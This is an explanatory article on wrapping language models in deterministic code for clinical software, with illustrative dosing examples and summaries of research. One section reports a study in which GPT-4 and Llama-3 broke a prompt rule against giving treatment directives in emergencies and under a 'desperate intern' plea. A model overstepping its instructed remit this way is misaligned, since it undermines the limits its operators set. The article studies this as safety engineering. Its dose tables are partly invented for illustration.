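# Deterministic wrappers around large language models in clinical software

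## What a deterministic wrapper is and why clinical software uses one

A deterministic wrapper is ordinary program code that sits between a large language model and anything the model's output could affect. The model reads a request and proposes an action. The wrapper checks the proposal against a list of actions that people approved in advance, and runs the matching function only if the proposal is on the list.

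Developers of clinical software use this design because a language model can interpret the loose, abbreviated way clinicians write, but can also state a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. The wrapper blocks any action that nobody approved, provided its code has no bugs. No list of approved actions can stop the model from picking one that is wrong for the patient.

### How a model produces text, and what "deterministic" means

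A language model generates its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 introduction for infectious disease physicians, describes the training as learning to recognise and predict patterns in language, mostly from internet text. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

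p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over all tokens j

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. T is a setting called the temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Instructions in the prompt (the text that developers and users give the model) enter this calculation as more tokens. Developers train models to follow them, but the instructions only raise some scores and lower others. Since the exponential of a finite number is never zero, a continuation that the prompt forbids keeps some probability at any temperature above zero.

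A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Gary Weissman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that older AI systems do this, whereas a language model given the same input ten times returns ten different outputs. This slightly overstates the difference, because short answers often repeat and setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling. Even at zero, the output of a model on a provider's servers may vary slightly, because rounding errors can depend on what else the server is processing.

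Software can be deterministic without being predictable. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) make this distinction in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, and they disagree with engineers who conclude that statistics cannot apply to the failures of deterministic software. A wrapper shows the difference because it always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, but nobody can say in advance which proposal the model will send. A tester can therefore check the wrapper's verdicts one by one, but has to estimate the behaviour of the whole system from samples.

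### One request from question to answer

The model makes its proposal as a tool call, a structured request to run one function with stated values. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, describes the interface as where the system selects functions, supplies arguments (the values a function needs) and receives outputs. The functions can be quite specialised, as in AgentMD, a system in that review that selects from more than 2,000 executable clinical calculators.

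Take an invented assistant that helps hospital doctors adjust drug doses to kidney function. A doctor has a patient's chart open and types: "enox to prevent clots, her kidneys are bad, what dose?" The wrapper passes this sentence to the model along with descriptions of the available tools, one of which looks up doses. The model generates:

`dose_lookup(drug = "enoxaparin", indication = "prevention")`

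So far this is only text and has no effect. The wrapper checks it using exact comparisons. It tests whether the text has the form of a tool call, whether this doctor may use `dose_lookup`, and whether the call has the two required arguments and no others. Then it looks for "enoxaparin" on the hospital's list of drugs and "prevention" on the list of indications. In general, the wrapper accepts a call only if the tool is approved and each argument is on the list of approved values for that argument. If any comparison fails, the wrapper discards the call and either shows a fixed message or asks the model to try again. Many systems also prevent the model from generating malformed calls.

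Next the wrapper runs the tool. The function takes the patient's identity from the open chart and fetches her age (78), weight (60 kg) and latest blood creatinine (1.5 mg/dL). It estimates her kidney function as creatinine clearance, using the Cockcroft–Gault formula with its factor of 0.85 for women:

(140 − 78) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.5) ≈ 29 mL/min

The dose table in this example follows the drug's US label and has a separate row for a clearance below 30, which gives a dose of 30 mg once a day for prevention. The wrapper puts that dose into a fixed sentence, with the clearance and the creatinine date beside it, and displays the sentence. The model does no arithmetic, and the dose never passes through it.

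Now suppose the patient already has a clot in her leg, and the doctor's message was a more hurried "enox, clot, bad kidneys". If the model again picks "prevention", every comparison succeeds and the screen shows 30 mg. The row for treatment gives 1 mg per kilogram, which for her is 60 mg. The wrapper has worked as designed, but the patient gets half the dose she needs unless the doctor notices. Wrappers therefore often hold certain calls until a person approves them. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes explicit thresholds to determine which actions run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which go to someone more senior.

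Research systems divide the work in a similar way. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system for emergency and intensive care. Its model receives a question with named options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. A deterministic controller then carries out the most probable action, and orders a given test if its probability reaches 0.5. On the records of 546 past emergency admissions across 12 diseases, the system's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 86.5% of cases, against 86.1% to 91.7% for a comparison system whose models write out their reasoning and tool calls. Decision2Care took about 2 seconds per case, while the comparison system took more than 90.

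Among the common diseases, the system did worst on cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, giving 144 wrong answers in five runs over 129 patients. In 103 of them, it chose the code for gallstones without inflammation, which is a valid code from the approved list.

### The older half of the design

Rule-based clinical software is decades older than language models. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers wrote MYCIN, which applied several hundred if-then rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections. Hospital ordering systems still use simpler rules to warn of allergies and doses above the maximum. Such programs are easy to inspect and always give the same output for the same input. But they need their inputs as coded fields, so they can't use a sentence like "her kidneys are bad" until someone converts it to a number or picks an entry from a menu.

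Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that clinical systems should keep a "deterministic clinical core" of this kind for its clear rules, controlled updates and reproducible behaviour. They add a language model that compares the core's output with the patient's recent history and flags mismatches. A wrapper does the reverse, using code to check the model, and a system can include both kinds of check.

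Papers differ somewhat on how much of the work code should do. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) assigns any task with a fixed algorithm or formula, such as a dose calculation, to an external tool. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026) goes further for routine health summaries, where code does the arithmetic, selects what to report and controls which facts may enter the text, and the model only supplies the wording. The same paper acknowledges that diagnosis and treatment planning may need a different split. The dosing assistant needs a different split because someone or something has to turn the doctor's sentence into a drug and an indication. Old rule-based programs left only this step to a person, who chose from a menu.

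### Limiting a model by instruction

Developers can limit a model in the prompt, in a check on the finished output, or at the step where output turns into action. Using the prompt takes by far the least work, since it requires only a paragraph of English.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested how well a large language model follows instructions in its prompt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some decision-support software as a medical device, including software that gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or that advises in an emergency. Using a prompt based on the FDA's criteria, the team told the model that it was a support tool without device authorisation, that it "must adhere strictly" to two rules, and that a specific treatment directive would break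 them, especially in a time-critical illness.

They gave this prompt to GPT-4 and Llama-3, in the versions of May 2024, across five settings: cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each setting the model first received a question about preventive care and then an emergency, for example a cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. Last came a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. Because the outputs vary, the team ran every sequence five times, which makes 25 responses per model for each type of request. These are the shares of responses that broke the rules, as the preprint of September 2024 reports them:

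| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final text) | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" plea | 80% | 36% |

The models followed the instruction when questions were calm but broke it in emergencies, where it mattered most. The team meant the plea to break the models' restraint, but it produced fewer violations than the plain emergency question. The preprint also describes all the advice as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its table of examples, where Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose is to give aspirin. The table may contain an error. The main result does not depend on whether the advice was good, because the team was measuring whether the models stayed within their remit, and any advice outside it counted as a violation.

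The study "Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output" appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 7 March 2025. Weissman told Penn LDI that the models broke the rules even when the prompt included one or several examples of acceptable responses.

Newer models have replaced both of the ones in the study, so its percentages don't show how often a current model would break the same rules. The FDA also revised its guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026, according to *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026), a review by the consultancy Innolitics. But an instruction still works by shifting the probabilities of a model's outputs, so the model may not follow it. British regulators have the same worry. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which covers a workshop on medical products built on language models,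 warns of non-deterministic behaviour and of capabilities beyond those the manufacturer validated.

### AnemiaCare HD, a "deterministic" model without a wrapper

More careful instructions can produce very different results. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, December 2025) describes AnemiaCare HD, a Mayo Clinic system that recommends anaemia treatment for patients on dialysis. The treatments are intravenous iron and drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. The hospital's protocol sets the doses by rule. For instance, it stops the stimulating drug when haemoglobin exceeds 12.5 g/dL, and stops iron when ferritin, a measure of stored iron, exceeds 1,200 ng/mL.

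The team tested two versions on 300 simulated cases each, and two kidney specialists compared every recommendation with the protocol. The first version used a loosely worded prompt, and only 96 of its recommendations (32%) matched. Some of the others were to continue the stimulating drug above the haemoglobin limit or to give iron to patients who already had too much. All 300 recommendations from the second version matched.

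The paper calls this second version deterministic, but nearly everything in its description suggests that the rules were applied through the prompt rather than by program code. It presents the change between versions as a redesign of the prompt and calls the method "deterministic prompt engineering". The system had to fit within 8,000 characters, a limit more natural for a box of instructions than for a program. The public version is a custom GPT, a copy of ChatGPT that its maker configures mainly by writing instructions. The discussion section says that a classical rule engine could in theory have encoded the same rules, which implies that none did. The paper does mention that the system "blocked" free text outside a template and fell back on a standard message when the model deviated, but it identifies no component outside the model that did the blocking.

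"Deterministic" has two meanings in this literature. For AnemiaCare HD, it means running a model at temperature zero with a fixed template and very explicit instructions. A wrapper is deterministic in the sense that code outside the model decides what takes effect. A buyer who sees the word on a product sheet should ask whether the rules are in the prompt or in code outside the model.

The difference affects how much we can conclude from a perfect score. Zero failures in 300 independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 1% (the largest p for which (1 − p)^300 is at least 0.05). The trials also covered only one release of the platform, and a provider's update can change how a model responds to the same prompt. If a line of code stops iron above 1,200, we can read the code to find out what happens at 1,300.

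Writing a protocol as code also makes its gaps easier to notice. The iron rules, as printed in the paper, don't cover a patient with a ferritin of 400 ng/mL and a transferrin saturation (another measure of iron supply) of 18%. A programmer who writes these rules as a function has to decide what it returns for that patient. A model with the same rules in its prompt will probably produce a plausible answer, and nobody may notice that the rules don't cover the case.

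Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues give other reasons for using a model. It explains its recommendations in clinical language and asks for missing values in conversation. A wrapper keeps both advantages, since the model can still talk to the clinician while a function applies the protocol.

### Checking finished text, or accepting only listed calls

Another common safeguard is to let the model write freely and then check the result. The check may use code or a second model, though a second model brings back the uncertainty of the first. *CureAgent* (2025) uses a code module that applies pattern matching to fit a model's draft conclusions into a required format and to make the answers to identical questions agree. The module is fully deterministic, but it starts from the draft's conclusions, so a wrong conclusion is still wrong after formatting.

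Checking a reply for safety is harder than checking its format, because the checker must recognise bad advice in any wording. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible replies of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. By contrast, if each call to the dosing assistant's lookup tool takes one of 400 drugs and one of 3 indications, there are only 1,200 possible calls, and a pharmacist could review them all in a week or two.

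It also matters when an output filter runs. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in response to some preventive care questions, in one of five runs for family medicine and three of five for psychiatry. Moments later, an apology replaced the text. This looks like an output filter that ran after the display had started, though the preprint does not identify the mechanism. The team counted these responses as compliant because the final text was compliant, but a clinician watching the screen would already have read the advice.

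A wrapper also examines output, so it differs from a checker partly in degree. However, it examines a small structured object before anything has happened, and it rejects by default. A checker blocks the bad output it is designed to detect and lets everything else through, including anything its developers did not foresee. With a wrapper, an unforeseen case makes the call fail, which usually only frustrates the user.

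### Confined and unconfined software

"Regulation of clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Age of Agents", a response to Weissman's study, distinguishes confined from unconfined software. The details here are second-hand, from OwnYourAI's *Navigating AI's Frontier*, a commercial and apparently machine-written summary of the article. Confined software produces outputs from a predefined, bounded set. Its outputs follow from its inputs either in a fixed way or with predictable variability, and testers can evaluate it exhaustively against a dataset. Unconfined software takes unstructured input and can produce anything expressible in language, including fabrications. On this account, existing rules for medical software suit confined systems, including AI cores that a manufacturer has "wrapped" for a stated purpose, but general-purpose chatbots need new kinds of rules.

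A wrapped language model falls partly on each side. Its actions come from a finite list, but its input is as unstructured as any chatbot's. Its choice from the list may differ between runs, so it belongs with the systems of predictable variability only once somebody has measured how often the choice varies and how often it is wrong.

Whether the assistant is confined can depend on how its reply to the user is written. If the dosing assistant prints "30 mg once a day" from a template, the whole path from the tool call to the screen is confined. Some developers will want the model to phrase the answer, because templates read stiffly. The model might then add that the doctor should consider stopping the patient's aspirin. No tool produced that advice and no list contains it, so the assistant is unconfined again.

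## Choosing what the model decides and writing the lists of tools and values

Developers can assign several jobs, including phrasing the answer, to either the model or code. Each job assigned to the model makes new errors possible, so developers should decide which jobs it will do before they write the lists of tools and values.

### The dosing assistant in full

With its steps separated, the dosing assistant has five tools:

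- `fetch_creatinine` returns the latest blood creatinine and its date.
- `fetch_weight` returns the latest weight and its date.
- `compute_clearance` estimates creatinine clearance.
- `dose_lookup` returns the dose for a drug and a clearance band.
- `refer_to_pharmacist` passes the request to a person.

The patient is the same 78-year-old, 60 kg woman, but her creatinine has risen to 1.6 mg/dL, which lowers her clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula from 29 to 27 mL/min.

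The dose table has three clearance bands, invented for illustration: under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or more. She falls in the lowest. The drug list has separate entries for enoxaparin to prevent clots and enoxaparin to treat them, so choosing an entry also specifies the indication.

### Six jobs, from least to most freedom

The model's smallest possible role is to sort requests. It reads the doctor's message and picks one intent from a short list, such as "dose for kidney function" or "explain the last dose", and code then runs a fixed series of tools. Doctors can phrase requests however they like, and a reviewer can check every path the software could take. This design adds the risk that the model misreads a request. For example, "Does she still need enox?" is a question about stopping the drug. If the model classifies it as a dosing request, the software gives the doctor a correct dose for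 a drug that the patient may no longer need.

If the model picks the tool instead, a doctor can ask for a single step, such as the latest creatinine, and the developer doesn't have to define an intent for it in advance. But the model may pick a tool that runs without error and doesn't suit the patient. The Cockcroft–Gault estimate means little for a patient on dialysis, for whom the model might call `dose_lookup` when it should call `refer_to_pharmacist`.

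When the model fills in a tool's arguments, one tool can serve hundreds of drugs, but the model can also choose the right tool and give it a wrong value, as in the earlier mix-up between preventing and treating a clot. Developers can reduce this risk by taking values from somewhere other than the model. In the dosing assistant, the model supplies only the drug. Code supplies the clearance band and the patient's identity, so the model can't get them wrong.

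Some facts exist only in free text, such as a weight that a nurse wrote in a note but nobody entered in the chart. A model can extract the weight, which an exact comparison could not do reliably, but it may return a plausible wrong value. Suppose the note also says the patient weighed 80 kg last year, and the model extracts that figure. Her calculated clearance would be 37 mL/min instead of 27, which would put her in the next dose band. A range check would miss the error because it would accept both weights.

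When the model also chooses the order of the calls, it can respond to what it finds, perhaps by looking for an older weight when the latest is missing. But the number of possible paths grows quickly. Five tools allow 19,530 sequences of one to six calls, before counting differences in arguments. A sequence can omit a necessary step even when every call in it is valid. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents (models that plan and carry out several steps) on long healthcare workflows, attributes 23.3% of failures to a required final action that the agent never took. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, argue that free choice of calls makes the path unstable and leaves it unclear who is accountable. They propose that code follow predefined pathways, with set branches and points where a clinician reviews the case.

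Letting the model word the reply gives it the most freedom. It can explain a dose and answer follow-up questions, but it can also add its own advice, leave out a warning or copy a number wrongly. One compromise is to have the model write the sentence with a gap for the dose and let code fill it. This prevents the model from miscopying the dose, but the rest of the sentence can still be wrong.

How much the model decides is separate from how much the software may do without a person. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for the latter: information, advice, actions that a person confirms each time, bounded actions without case-by-case approval, and adaptive management. It assigns a level to each task and action in its workflow, so one product can have several. The dosing assistant gives advice when it displays a dose. If it placed the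 order by itself, it would move up two levels, even if the model still only picked an intent.

### Following a guideline with rules or with reasoning

Clinical guidelines are a convenient place to test the division of labour because their decision rules are already written down. Lu, Guo and colleagues did so in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026), using a system called MedDEx.

In MedDEx the model reads the patient's record and, for each condition in the guideline, picks a value from a predefined set, which for some conditions includes "unknown". For lung cancer it also extracts raw findings such as the tumour's size and the affected lymph nodes. Code works out the stage from those findings, follows the guideline's decision tree to a treatment scenario, and gives the model the matching guideline text. The model then writes a plan within that scenario. Two much larger models,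 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the rule code. The researchers checked the code against the guidelines and froze it before the tests.

In the most direct comparison, the team gave the model and the code the same facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct stage. Each had to choose one of nine treatment scenarios, and the model was given progressively more help. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the reference scenario, which a keyword program had derived from the treating clinician's plan.

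| Who chose the scenario | All cases | Not metastatic | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the list of scenarios | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 |
| + the guideline's entry rules | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 |
| + five sampled answers combined | 36.1 | 58.2 | 12.5 |
| + constrained decoding, without step-by-step reasoning | 12.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
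| Rule code with the same facts | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

The code beat the best version of the model by about 20 points, and nearly all of that lead came from metastatic disease, where the order of the rules matters. The code checks first for a treatable mutation, then for progression after earlier treatment, and finally whether the remaining patients have few metastases. With step-by-step reasoning, the model found the right broad group of scenarios as often as the code did, in 94.2% of cases, but it missed finer distinctions.

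The row for constrained decoding shows that restricting a model to valid outputs does not ensure that it chooses the correct one. Constrained decoding blocks any output outside the list, so the model could produce only valid scenario names, but it produced the wrong one 88% of the time. The restriction may not be the whole cause, since the team also turned off step-by-step reasoning for that test.

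The models that had to follow the guideline were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would have followed the rules it helped write. The gap would probably be narrower with GPT-6 Astra. The reference scenarios are also imperfect because they come from clinicians' plans, which no independent panel judged. The code's 20% mismatch rate may include cases where the clinician had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

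Rules depend heavily on the facts they receive. The researchers left the rule code unchanged, this time starting from the patient's record, and removed the parts that prepared its input. Agreement on the scenario fell from 67.0% to 65.3% without the code that computes the stage, then to 54.5% without a separate model call for staging, and then to 24.7% when a free-text summary replaced the form. Reading the record was the weak point throughout. One of the models got the full stage right in only 26.9% of the English cases even when code computed the stage, compared with 8.1% when the model named the stage itself. In one case, a comparison system missed a positive lymph node that the record described and treated the patient as having none.

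Rules help less when the guideline leaves several options open. On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases, MedDEx reached the guideline's conclusion 96.3% of the time with one of the models, compared with 83.7% for the best method that had the model apply the guideline itself. On the multiple-choice benchmark MedGUIDE, the two approaches scored 69.7% and 69.4%, because the rules often allowed more than one answer and the model had to choose. MedDEx still needed only 2 model calls and about 1 second per case there, compared with 21 calls and 152 seconds for a system of several conversing agents.

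Other studies weakly support this. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 clinical systems that combine a language model with explicit rules or structured knowledge, and sorted them by how much authority the rules had over the model. The median improvement over each study's own baseline rose from 9% in the group with the least authority to 40% in the group where rules could reject an answer and make the model try again. But only 14 studies gave usable comparisons, the groups' ranges overlap widely, and the reviewers rated all 21 at high risk of bias. Repeated checking also led to waits of up to 88 seconds and, in one study, raised costs a hundredfold. MedDEx avoids these problems because its code makes the decision once, without having the model try again.

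### The case for agents that write code

A closed list contains only what its designers thought of. Suppose the doctor asks whether the patient's clearance has fallen since she started a new blood pressure drug. None of the five tools can answer this question, although the record holds the necessary data. An agent that writes its own code could find the start date, fetch the creatinine results from before and after it, and compare them.

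Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeClinic*, make this objection to fixed toolboxes and add that experts have to keep maintaining them. One team in the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues spent 18 months encoding the rules for cancer staging. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes code as turning a fixed set of tools into an open-ended set of actions, but notes that the code must be isolated and verified.

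There is good evidence that writing code helps. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) asked agents 2,931 questions about real patient records in FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health data. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20% correctly when it could only retrieve records and reason in words, and 50% when it could also run its own Python code. Fixed tools may also matter less as models improve. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which covers programming and not medicine, concludes that predefined tools support weaker models but can burden stronger ones that can compose complex commands.

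Still, an accuracy of 50% is far too low for dosing, and later tests are not much more reassuring. In CodeClinic, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly answered 53.1% of questions about intensive care records when it had only a database query tool. Its accuracy was 58.4% on simple questions and 41.1% on those that build on several other calculations. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 on writing code for standard clinical measures such as organ failure scores. Only 13 of 280 runs passed every check, and detailed written instructions raised that to 25. Both benchmarks are harsh because they accept only one definition of each measure, and newer models would probably do better.

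A pharmacist can review `dose_lookup` once, before any patient depends on it. Even with a better model, nobody can review code in advance if an agent writes it anew for each question, and the doctor who receives the answer is unlikely to read the code.

Models can write the tools ahead of time instead. Ossowski and colleagues had a model turn written guidelines into Python functions and tested each function on about 100 labelled examples. They accepted a function if it scored above 90%, and otherwise kept the best attempt. Using these functions, a small model's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.3%, and it used 23% fewer tokens per question. A 90% pass mark would be much too low for a function that calculates doses, but drafting and testing tools this way suits a wrapper well, provided that people review each function before it goes on the list. A hospital could record the requests its assistant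 turns away, have a model draft tools for the common ones, and put the drafts through the usual approval.

Letting the model write its own code may well be the better choice for analyzing old records, where an analyst will check the result. Restricting it to a closed list is safer when a doctor will act on a dose within minutes, though some reasonable questions will get no answer.

### Writing a tool entry

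The technical part of a tool entry is short. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives models between 3 and 24 clinical tools per task, each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. A model can choose and call a tool with this information, but a hospital also needs to know which patients the tool suits and who is responsible for it before approving it.

Xu and colleagues propose a fuller record called a skill card. Their "skill" is a clinical capability that may contain models, rules or simulations, and its card has ten fields: objective, intended patients, inputs, outputs, operating boundary, exclusions, validation evidence, safety checks and fallback, human oversight, and monitoring. A registry stores the cards with version numbers and units. The surrounding software, the Clinical Harness, uses the registry to control what runs, blocking any skill that has no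 card and any request outside a card's limits.

Xu and colleagues' worked example is nine skills for osteoporosis. One estimates bone density from routine CT scans. Its card limits it to validated scanner settings, excludes scans where metal hides the vertebrae, and requires it to withhold the result when image quality is poor. Another suggests treatments and takes kidney function as an input. Its card forbids it to place orders, prescribe or adjust doses, however reasonable the request. The cards are a specification, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that nine validated skills exist or report any test of the registry.

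For the dosing assistant, an entry on these lines for `compute_clearance` might read as follows, with invented limits:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate creatinine clearance in order to choose a dose band |
| Intended use | Adult inpatients who need a drug on the dose list |
| Inputs and units | Age (years), sex, weight (kg), blood creatinine (mg/dL), all from the record |
| Output | Clearance in mL/min, unrounded, with the creatinine date |
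| Preconditions | Creatinine under 48 hours old and stable; weight from this admission; no dialysis |
| If a precondition fails | Return no number and run `refer_to_pharmacist` |
| Owner | A named pharmacist for the content, a named engineer for the code |
| Version | 1.0, with approval date and test results |

The word "unrounded" is needed because rounding can change which row applies. With a creatinine of 1.48 mg/dL, the patient's clearance would be 29.7 mL/min. If the code rounded this to 30 before choosing the band, it would move her up to the middle row. The entry for `dose_lookup` also has to define "30 to 49" as 30 up to but not including 50, because otherwise a clearance of 49.5 would have no row.

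Combining two correct tools can also produce a wrong result. Xu and colleagues warn that separately validated skills may assume different populations or definitions, and they want a skill to get a new version number after every change so that maintainers can find whatever depends on it. This mistake is easy to make with kidney function. Many laboratories report an estimated filtration rate, which comes from a different formula than Cockcroft–Gault and is scaled to a standard body size. For this patient, the current US version of that formula gives about 33. If a developer fed the laboratory's figure into a dose table with Cockcroft–Gault bands, the table would put the patient in the wrong band even though neither tool had a bug.

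Completeness seems to matter more than format. On eight of their tasks, Ill and colleagues compared a full set of written clinical rules with the same kind of content packaged as a "skill" file for agents. The rules alone raised the average score by 0.162 on a scale from 0 to 1. The skill file added another 0.024, too little to distinguish from zero. Their models wrote code rather than choosing tools, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests working on preconditions and edge cases before the template.

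### Building the value lists

An argument such as a drug or a laboratory test needs a closed list of values, which developers can build from large public code systems. In the United States, RxNorm gives each drug a standard number. LOINC does the same for laboratory tests and bedside measurements, and ICD-10 and SNOMED CT cover diagnoses.

A code identifies a value more precisely than a name does. "Creatinine" may refer to a blood test or a urine test, and LOINC has separate codes for them. LOINC also has separate codes for blood creatinine in mg/dL and in µmol/L, the unit that most European laboratories use. The patient's creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL is 141 µmol/L. If `compute_clearance` read 141 as mg/dL, it would return a clearance of 0.3 mL/min.

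Searching by a standard code fails if the hospital stored the measurement under a different code. One agent tested by Lee and colleagues had to find when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day. It searched for the correct LOINC code, found nothing, and replied that no such measurement existed. The record did hold a rate of 21 from two in the morning, under a local code. A wrapper whose `fetch_creatinine` accepts a single LOINC code would fail in the same way every time. The list therefore needs a map from each standard code to all the local codes in use, and somebody has to test that map on the hospital's own data.

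In *Asclepius* (2026), a system that works in a simulated hospital, the ordering tools accept the ordinary terms doctors use, such as "CBC" or "morphine", and match them to exact catalogue entries, so the model doesn't have to recall codes. Some terms are still ambiguous. "MS", for example, has stood for both morphine sulfate and magnesium sulfate. When a term fits two entries, the matching step should prompt the doctor to choose instead of selecting the closer match.

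The people already responsible for a list's content should approve it. In many hospitals, a pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides which drugs are on the formulary, the list of drugs approved for use there, so it is the natural body to approve the drug list and the dose table. The laboratory can approve the test codes, and a clinician and the coding staff can review the diagnoses together. The review can follow the method in M4Bench, where two clinicians examined each specification independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They noticed, for instance, that a widely used public definition of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, leaves out angiotensin II. Software with that gap fails to count the drug and gives no error message.

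### "None of these" and "refer to a human"

Every list that the model chooses from needs to include "none of these" and "refer to a human". The first is for requests that nothing else on the list fits, such as a question about a drug that isn't in the dose table. The second is for requests that the software recognises but shouldn't handle, such as a dose for a patient on dialysis. Without these entries, a model restricted to listed values has to pick a wrong one or fail. Facts taken from notes also need an "unknown" value. Otherwise the model has to guess, or the code has to fill in a default that looks like a finding.

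*Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on ICPC-2, a classification of about 1,300 symptoms, diagnoses and procedures for general practice. The test used 437 expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a coding search engine. For each expression, a search over 73,563 labelled terms produced a ranked shortlist. The prompt instructed the model to return the best code, or an empty answer if no result was good enough.

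The researchers scored the models with F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts correct codes, FP counts wrong codes, and FN counts empty answers when a correct code was on the shortlist. The best model, GPT-4.5 preview, scored 0.874. Always taking the first search result, without a model, scored 0.804, and 28 of the 33 models beat that. GPT-4o without a shortlist scored only 0.427. The search therefore accounted for most of the performance, and the shortlist also nearly eliminated invented codes.

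For 16% of the expressions, the ten-item shortlist contained no correct code. Lengthening the shortlist to 200 items reduced this only to 13%, partly because some expressions were too vague to have a correct code. An empty answer was right in these cases, but the models rarely gave one. At least one model assigned a code to an unintelligible expression.

For 49% of the wrong codes, a correct code was on the shortlist and the model picked another. For 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, and for the remaining 16%, a correct code existed but the search had missed it. The model should have selected nothing in these last two groups, which make up about half of the wrong selections. F1 only partly reflects this, because a correct empty answer earns no credit beyond avoiding a false positive.

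The models date from early 2025 or before, each ran only once, and the expressions came without the clinical notes that would have settled some of the ambiguity. Newer models may leave the answer empty more often. Clinicians also make coding errors. De Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which 23 clinicians entered codes for simulated patients, and only about half of the codes were appropriate.

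So the list must include "none of these", but a developer shouldn't rely on the model to choose it. Code can drop search results that match poorly and keep an empty shortlist from reaching the model. It can also display the chosen entry in full ("enoxaparin to treat a clot") for the doctor to confirm before the dose appears. If the chart records dialysis or the creatinine is four days old, the preconditions of `compute_clearance` send the request to the pharmacist, whatever the model has chosen.

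## Enforcing the lists in code

A list of approved tools and drugs has no effect until code compares the model's proposals with it. The dosing assistant does this in seven steps:

```
answer(message, session):
    repeat up to 2 times:
        text = generate(message, only = permitted_set(session))   # 1 constrained decoding
        call = parse(text)
        if fits_schema(call): leave the loop                      # 2 schema
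    if not fits_schema(call):               refer
    if call not in permitted_set(session):  refer                 # 3 permitted set
    if not values_ok(call, session):        refer                 # 4 values, units, ranges
    if not authorised(call, session):       refuse                # 5 authorisation
    result = run(call, session.patient)                           # 6 execution
    return fill_template(result)                                  # 7 reply
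```

`session` records who has logged in and whose chart is open. `refer` sends the request to the pharmacist, `refuse` shows a fixed message, and both end the request. Step 1 restricts what the model can write, and steps 2 to 5 check its output. These checks would still block an unapproved call if step 1 had a bug, so a developer whose model provider doesn't offer constrained decoding can omit step 1, though more calls will be rejected.

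The request is the familiar one: "enox to prevent clots, her kidneys are bad, what dose?"

### Constrained decoding

A model gives every token a probability, and the software then draws one. Constrained decoding adds a mask between these two operations. Code works out which tokens could still lead to an approved call, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

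q(i) = p(i) / α if token i is allowed, and q(i) = 0 if it is not

α = Σ p(j), with the sum running over the allowed tokens j

The software sets a forbidden token's score to minus infinity before it computes the probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token can't appear at any temperature. A token forbidden only in the prompt can still appear.

Suppose the assistant allows three tools at this point, and each tool's name is a single token. The table gives invented probabilities for the doctor's question and for a question that no tool can answer, "How do I reverse enox if she bleeds?"

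| Next token | Dose question, before | After | Reversal question, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dose_lookup` | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| `fetch_creatinine` | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| `refer_to_pharmacist` | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

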